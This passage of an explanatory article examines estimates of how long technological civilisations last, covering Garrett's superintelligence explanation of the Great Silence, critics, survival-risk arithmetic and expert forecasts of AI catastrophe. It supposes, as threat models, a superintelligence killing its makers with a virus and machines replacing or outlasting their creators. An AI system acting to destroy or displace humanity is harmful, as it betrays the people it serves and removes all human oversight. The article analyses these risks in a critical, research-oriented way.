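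L also starts when a civilisation begins using radio, not when it develops superintelligence. Powerful broadcasting on Earth began around 1930, so on Garrett's estimate our detectable period would end between 2030 and 2130. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, we would have 0 to 100 years left. If it arrived in 2100, we would have at most 30. Treating L as a survival time after a singularity would therefore imply that we survive for less time if superintelligence arrives later, and nothing in Garrett's argument supports that.

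Naudé, an economist, does count from the arrival of superintelligence. He supposes that it raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast. All energy that people use ends up as heat, and he calculates that after about 26 years this heat would be enough to boil the oceans. (His own growth rate for energy, 31.5%, gives 30 years.) This is a limit on growth rather than an estimate of survival. A civilisation could avoid reaching that limit by growing more slowly or moving its industry into space. If it did neither, the heat would kill people long before the oceans boiled.

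### The missing machines

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and others have pointed out that an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist. It could build huge structures around stars to collect their energy, and astronomers should be able to see these structures. Centauri Dreams raises the same difficulty. Garrett says that machines would be especially well adapted to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. If so, a takeover by AI would make a civilisation easier to find.

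Garrett answers that the biological and machine civilisations perish together. This could happen in a nuclear war, since early AI may still need people to keep it running. But the answer doesn't apply to the superintelligence that kills its makers with a virus, because that machine no longer needs them.

Joint destruction would also have to be extremely reliable. Under Garrett's optimistic terms, a new civilisation appears every century, or 100 million over the galaxy's ten billion years. If only one in a million left behind machines that spread, there would have been 100 such machine civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about self-destruction in general, since a filter that eliminated only 99% of civilisations would do little to explain the silence.

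Another reply is that the machines survive but don't expand. They might hide from older and more dangerous rivals, explore simulated worlds, or have a goal that needs only one planet. They might also prefer small, cold computers far from any star, because erasing information takes less energy at low temperatures. But much less starlight would reach them there, so a machine that wanted to compute as much as possible would still have a reason to build near a star. Reasons like these may well keep some machines from expanding, but given Garrett's numbers, they would have to keep practically all of them from expanding to explain the silence.

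### Replacement instead of an end

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, drew a different conclusion from nearly the same interval. Marketplace (2010) quotes him as saying that a species invents thinking machines "within a few hundred years of inventing radio". According to *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010), he expected the machines to outlast their makers, and so expected any aliens we detect to be machines.

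Gizmodo quotes him giving shorter intervals, with computers coming within 50 years of radio and AI another 50 to 100 years later. The first radio transmissions were in the 1890s, so these intervals put AI between the 1990s and the 2040s. But in a talk reported by Live Science, he said it "doesn't matter" whether AI arrives in 2045 or 2250, because a few centuries are short compared with the time machines could last.

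For Shostak, the interval is the length of the biological phase, and L could be millions of years. He and Garrett agree that advanced AI follows soon after radio but disagree about what happens next, and the timing can't show who is right.

Garrett has since moved much closer to Shostak's view. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces L with a "detection window", the time during which a civilisation uses technology of a kind that we can detect. If its technological level K grows exponentially at a rate g, the window lasts

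ln(Kmax/Kmin)/g years,

where Kmin is the level at which we could first detect it and Kmax is the level at which it switches to something we can't detect. He assumes that Kmax is a million times Kmin. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, so the window is simply 20 doubling times.

| Technology doubles every | Detection window |
|---|---|
| 100 years (before industry) | 2,000 years |
| 25 years (late twentieth century) | 500 years |
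| 5 years (early AI) | 100 years |
| 1 year (superintelligence) | 20 years |

Garrett multiplies by 0.01 as before, so a window of 100 to 200 years still gives one or two detectable civilisations. In 2024 that window was the time until civilisations destroyed themselves. In the new theory it is only the time during which we can detect them, and they may be common and survive long afterwards. Heise's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations' Communication Undetectable for Too Short a Time?* calls the new theory significantly more optimistic and adds that nobody can currently confirm or refute either theory.

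The history of radio on Earth gives the detection window some support. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, notes that a few powerful analogue transmitters dominated our emissions from about 1930 to 1990. Since then we have used huge numbers of weak digital devices, which are harder to detect from a distance. Energy use is harder to hide because it produces waste heat whatever the technology, and Garrett recommends searching for that heat. To vanish from view, a civilisation would therefore have to use energy sparingly as well as give up radio.

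### Lindy's law for alien signals

Garrett uses a single typical value for L, but lifetimes could vary enormously. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, model the spread for signals that take energy to maintain, such as radio transmissions. They suppose that the number of signals lasting L years is proportional to

L^(−α),

for L between one year and a billion years. A larger α means that long-lived signals are rarer. If the average remaining life of a signal is a times its present age, as one version of Lindy's law has it, then α = 2 + 1/a. Remaining life equal to age therefore gives α = 3. The version that uses the median gives α = 2.

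We are more likely to detect a signal that lasts longer. If signals have started at a steady rate throughout the galaxy's history, the chance of detecting one is proportional to its lifetime, so the lifetimes of the signals we detect follow L^(1−α) instead. The table uses their formulas.

| α | 95% of all signals last less than | Median for detected signals | 95% of detected signals last less than |
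|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 million years | 500 million years | 950 million years |
| 2 | 20 years | 32,000 years | 350 million years |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 2 years | 20 years |

Under the two versions of Lindy's law, a detected signal has a median lifetime of 32,000 years or two years. The short times in the bottom row also depend on the assumed minimum lifetime of one year. If signals lasted at least a century, the 20 years would become 2,000.

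With α = 3, about ten billion signals, or roughly one a year, must have started during the galaxy's history for us to expect to detect one today. Garrett's optimistic terms give only one new civilisation a century, so each would have to produce about a hundred signals. The model describes how long transmissions last, and a civilisation can outlast many of them. We also can't use the model to determine which α is right until someone detects a signal.

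### Civilisations that collapse and recover

Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Case for Technosignatures* that a disaster need not end L permanently, because a civilisation could rebuild its lost technology as long as the species survives. They add that machines can outlive their makers, copy themselves and spread, so L could exceed the lifetime of all life on the home planet.

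*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates collapse and recovery in ten possible futures for humanity, each lasting 1,000 years. Every year, technology grows by a fixed amount and the civilisation uses some of its resources. The civilisation collapses if its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades, and starts again with a fraction of its original resources.

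The future called "Living with the Land" shows how this works. It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. Each recovery takes 100 years and restores 60 units, enough for another 24 years. In 1,000 years there is time for six recoveries, so the civilisation is active for

240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years.

The simulations, which vary these inputs slightly, give an average of 38%, the lowest of the ten futures. Seven of the futures collapse in every run and are active between 38% and 91% of the time. Another avoids collapse in about two-thirds of runs. The remaining two cannot collapse, because Blanco and colleagues gave them no resource depletion and no random disasters.

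They multiply the active share by the 1,000 years to get an effective L of between 380 and 1,000 years, and suggest that long dormant periods may help to explain the Great Silence. The effect is too small to explain much, because with Garrett's other terms it only reduces N from ten to about four. The model also cannot show how long a civilisation survives, because its rules make every collapse end in recovery.

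The model is more useful for comparing ways to reduce the damage. In most of the futures that collapse, slower use of resources and a fuller recovery make the biggest difference. In the high-technology future called "Sword of Damocles", the yearly risk of a random disaster matters most. Hostile AI enters the model only through that risk, and Blanco and colleagues chose its size themselves. They also leave out the possibility that machines replace people, so the simulations can't be used to decide between Garrett's and Shostak's accounts.

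### Inferring L from the silence

Garrett's calculation makes L look decisive because he fixes every other term. Sandberg and colleagues show how misleading this can be with an example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising around a star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, or 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. If the factors are instead drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several low values can easily occur together.

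They then did the same for the Drake equation, using ranges that reflect what scientists know about each term. The term for the origin of life is by far the most uncertain, spanning at least 200 powers of ten. The average N was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. Before accounting for the lack of any detected alien civilisations, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

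Next they calculated how much the silence should change these estimates, using several kinds of evidence, from searches of nearby stars to the lack of any settlement near us. The median for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median for L, which they had put at a million years, fell by a factor of 2 at most. The silence is evidence that at least one term is small, and that term is most likely the fraction of planets with life, because it could be almost any size. They conclude that the silence provides "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

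Their ranges also allow a direct test of Garrett's figure. They let L be anything from 100 years to ten billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, so an L of 100 to 200 years starts with a probability of about 4%. They also give a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, in which case we would observe silence whatever the value of L. The silence was therefore at least 38% likely. Observing it can multiply the 4% by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6, which gives a probability of no more than 10%.

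The 4% depends on the range Sandberg and colleagues chose for L, so someone with independent reasons to expect early disaster could start with a higher figure. The limit of 2.6 depends on how uncertain the origin of life is. If biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps behind us to less than seven powers of ten, Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion could change. In particular, if life and intelligence turned out to arise easily, the silence would be much stronger evidence that civilisations don't last or don't spread.

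## Constant yearly risk or a single dangerous passage

The silence of the galaxy is weak evidence about how long civilisations last, so most estimates for our own start from particular dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. To estimate a civilisation's lifetime from a danger, a forecaster has to assume how the risk changes over time. It might stay the same every year, or come mostly in one difficult period, such as the arrival of superintelligence. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called the danger of moving from one situation to another a "step risk". Toby Ord calls it a transition risk.

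### The arithmetic of survival

Let r be the hazard rate, the probability per year that something destroys a civilisation that has survived so far. If r never changes, the chance of surviving for T years is exp(−rT). The median lifetime is 0.69/r and the average is 1/r. Garrett's 100 to 200 years, taken as an average, corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.5% to 1% a year.

Now suppose that the only danger is a single passage, which destroys the civilisation with probability q. Survival drops to 1 − q and stays there. With both kinds of danger, and the passage at the start, the chance of surviving for T years is

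(1 − q) · exp(−rT).

| Yearly risk r | Passage risk q | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Median lifetime | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37% | 0.005% | 69 years | 100 years |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 0.004% | 59 years | 90 years |
| 0.01% | 0 | 99% | 90% | 6,900 years | 10,000 years |
| 0.01% | 10% | 89% | 81% | 5,900 years | 9,000 years |
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 90% | unlimited | unlimited |

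In the fourth row, the passage accounts for about ten of the eleven percentage points of risk in the first century. Over longer periods, r matters far more than the passage. Removing the passage lengthens the average life by a ninth, while cutting r from 1% to 0.01% makes it a hundred times as long. Removing the passage adds ten years to the average life if r is 1%, but a thousand years if r is 0.01%.

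A gradually shrinking yearly risk lies between these two cases. The chance of survival levels off above zero if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 0.2% a year and shrinks by 1% of itself each year, the total is 0.2 and the chance of survival levels off at exp(−0.2), or 82%. If the risk shrinks ten times as slowly, the chance levels off at 14%. Gott's rule implies a yearly risk of one divided by the civilisation's age that year, which shrinks so slowly that the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero.

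### A million people with the means

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) works out the constant-hazard case. If E people or groups have the means to end civilisation, and each independently has a probability P per year of doing so, on purpose or by accident, then the chance of surviving for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). For small P, the hazard rate is about E × P per year and the median lifetime is about 0.69/(E × P) years.

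If a million actors are able to destroy a civilisation, and each has a one in a billion chance of doing so in any given year, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and the civilisation's median lifetime is about 700 years. If the number of actors also grows by 2% a year, the median falls to about 135 years.

The million comes from a scenario in which hospitals around the world employ people to engineer viruses that treat cancer. For a rough idea of how many people have relevant skills, Sotos counted people who had published papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. There were about 1.56 million, of whom up to 180,000 had written at least five. But far fewer people engineer organisms, and the count doesn't give a value for P. Sotos calls a P of one in a billion optimistic, but at one in a trillion the median lifetime would be 700,000 years. The model is therefore better for showing how small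 risks add up across many people than for estimating a civilisation's lifetime.

Sotos argues that developing defences might not end the danger soon, because each new weapon may need its own defence, which has to be in use worldwide before the disease takes hold. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years.

Sotos also calculates that only one civilisation in 10^24 would survive for 56,000 years, which would be enough to explain the Great Filter. Like Garrett's, this explanation fails if even one civilisation in a million finds lasting protection. Uncertainty about our own risk also makes very long survival more likely. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero, the average is still Sotos's 0.1%, but the chance of surviving for 10,000 years is 50% instead of 0.005%.

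### The time of perils

Carl Sagan thought the danger could be temporary. In a passage that Thorstad (2023) quotes in *High risk, low reward*, Sagan imagined civilisations on many worlds acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some perish, while others "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and get through "the time of perils". Derek Parfit's related idea of the "hinge of history" is that we live at an especially influential time. Parfit thought so much might depend on this time because extinction would prevent all the lives that could have followed, which would make a war that killed everyone many times worse than one that killed 99% of people.

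Ord argues that the present level of danger can't last. At his estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years, so either people reduce the risk or it destroys them. This is a good reason to expect the dangerous period to be short, but it leaves open how it ends. Ord hopes for what he calls existential security, in which new norms, treaties and institutions keep the risk low.

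Superintelligence might bring that about if it were aligned, meaning it reliably pursued the goals people intended. In Sotos's terms, it could lower E by developing defences before anyone had the weapons, or lower P by detecting plots and accidents early. Bostrom suggests that it might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage all such risks. Such protection could also do serious harm. Sotos doesn't know whether anything "short of pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce P to zero, and a permanent world dictatorship could itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

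The argument also holds only if the dangerous passage happens once. If a new technology brought another 10% risk every century, the chance of survival would fall below half after seven centuries. The risk would average about 0.1% a year, the same as in Sotos's example.

If superintelligence would end the other dangers, delaying it prolongs exposure to them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity. The formula above shows why. Suppose that waiting ten years makes the passage safer and that everything after it is safe. With r at 0.1% during the wait, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers q from 10% to below about 9%. With r at 1%, q has to fall to about 0.5%. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove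 fatal", but he is weighing the interests of people now alive, who have less time to wait than a civilisation does.

### Why would the risk fall?

Thorstad objects that the claim that risk will fall needs its own argument. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise.

The risk would also have to fall soon. At 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten and about a 0.001% chance of surviving fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense for them to concentrate on surviving, but if it lasts all year, they would do better to enjoy the time left.

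He examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a single community. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so he estimates that unity would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to whoever governs. The risk would have to fall about 1,700-fold to go from Ord's estimate of the total, one in six per century, to Ord's estimate for natural disasters alone, one in 10,000.

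An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives another reason to expect the yearly risk to fall. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some conditions the hazard rate then falls exponentially, and the probability of survival levels off above zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments. His main objection is that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks come from technology, including technology meant for safety. For example, a system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, though each country would rather leave the expense to others.

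The last reason is that people might settle other planets. Like one of Garrett's critics, Thorstad doubts that this would stop a hostile superintelligence, though it would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. Distance between star systems might help, but only after many millennia.

Thorstad doesn't answer the argument from superintelligence, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. His objection therefore doesn't refute the version of the time of perils hypothesis that matters most after a singularity, but supporters of that version still have to explain why a world with superintelligence would stay safe.

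The value of reducing the risk depends heavily on whether it is constant. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is constant, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century of human life. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that, the same reduction is worth 160 centuries.

### Estimates of the risk

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord repeated the risk estimates from his 2020 book for the next 100 years: 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He thought none had changed much, though nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen.

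In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated such risks for several months. Hadshar gives the results for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the totals for all causes. The institute's newest figures, from May and June 2026, are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). That survey compared a future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 with one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

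| Forecast | Event | Period | From AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential | 100 years | 10% | 17% |
| 2022 experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% | 6% |
| 2022 superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% | 1% |
| 2022 experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 12% | 20% |
| 2022 superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2.1% | 9% |
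| 2026 experts, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% | – |
| 2026 experts, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 10% | 15% |

Much of the variation comes from the definitions. In 2022 the experts thought an AI catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction caused by AI. Estimates are much higher under the looser definition in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which counts a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years.

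The disagreement between experts and superforecasters is harder to dismiss. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by a factor of eight. Their records don't show which group to trust, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds them about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

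### Are the numbers any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard such figures. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or with a reliable theory. Asteroid forecasters can use both, since astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither, so they rely on personal judgement.

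A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same answers but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. They think governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, which such guesses can't provide, and should choose policies that help across a range of possible risks.

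One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and that a policy that works across the range of possible risks also has to work if the risk is high. The reply is right about the decision, because leaving AI unrestricted is also a bet on the size of the risk, but it doesn't make the estimates any better. Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan later co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper on the institute's expert panel.

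Their criticism applies even more strongly to estimates of how long civilisation will last, because these also need a figure for the risk after superintelligence, when there will be even less experience to go on.

### From a risk by 2100 to a lifetime

The table takes Ord's one in six for the next hundred years and varies only what happens afterwards.

| Risk per century after the first | Median lifetime | Average lifetime |
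|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 1 in 3 | 230 years | 300 years |
| Stays at 1 in 6 | 380 years | 550 years |
| Falls to 1 in 100 | 5,200 years | 8,400 years |
| Falls to 1 in 10,000 | 510,000 years | 830,000 years |

All four rows fit the same forecast for this century, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of the risk by 2100 would leave a civilisation's lifetime uncertain by a factor of more than two thousand.

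A few surveys give some idea of which pattern forecasters expect. In 2026, experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe under rapid progress at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. The yearly risk declines, but far less than it would if a single dangerous passage were followed by safety.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 study that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The groups differed by about 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. But over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of AI doing humanity severe harm at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. The second question covered more kinds of harm, but the two groups seem to disagree partly about when the danger will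 come.

After the 2022 tournament, some participants also estimated the risk of human extinction if AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, which is consistent with a constant yearly risk starting around 2050. The experts gave 6% and 7%. At a constant yearly risk, their 6% would have risen to about 17% by 2200, so they apparently expected a dangerous passage followed by much greater safety. But only 23 experts answered, and the pattern was weaker when the question described the transition as economic growth of more than 15% in a year. They then gave 3% by 2100 and 5% by 2200, compared with about 9% by 2200 at a constant yearly risk.
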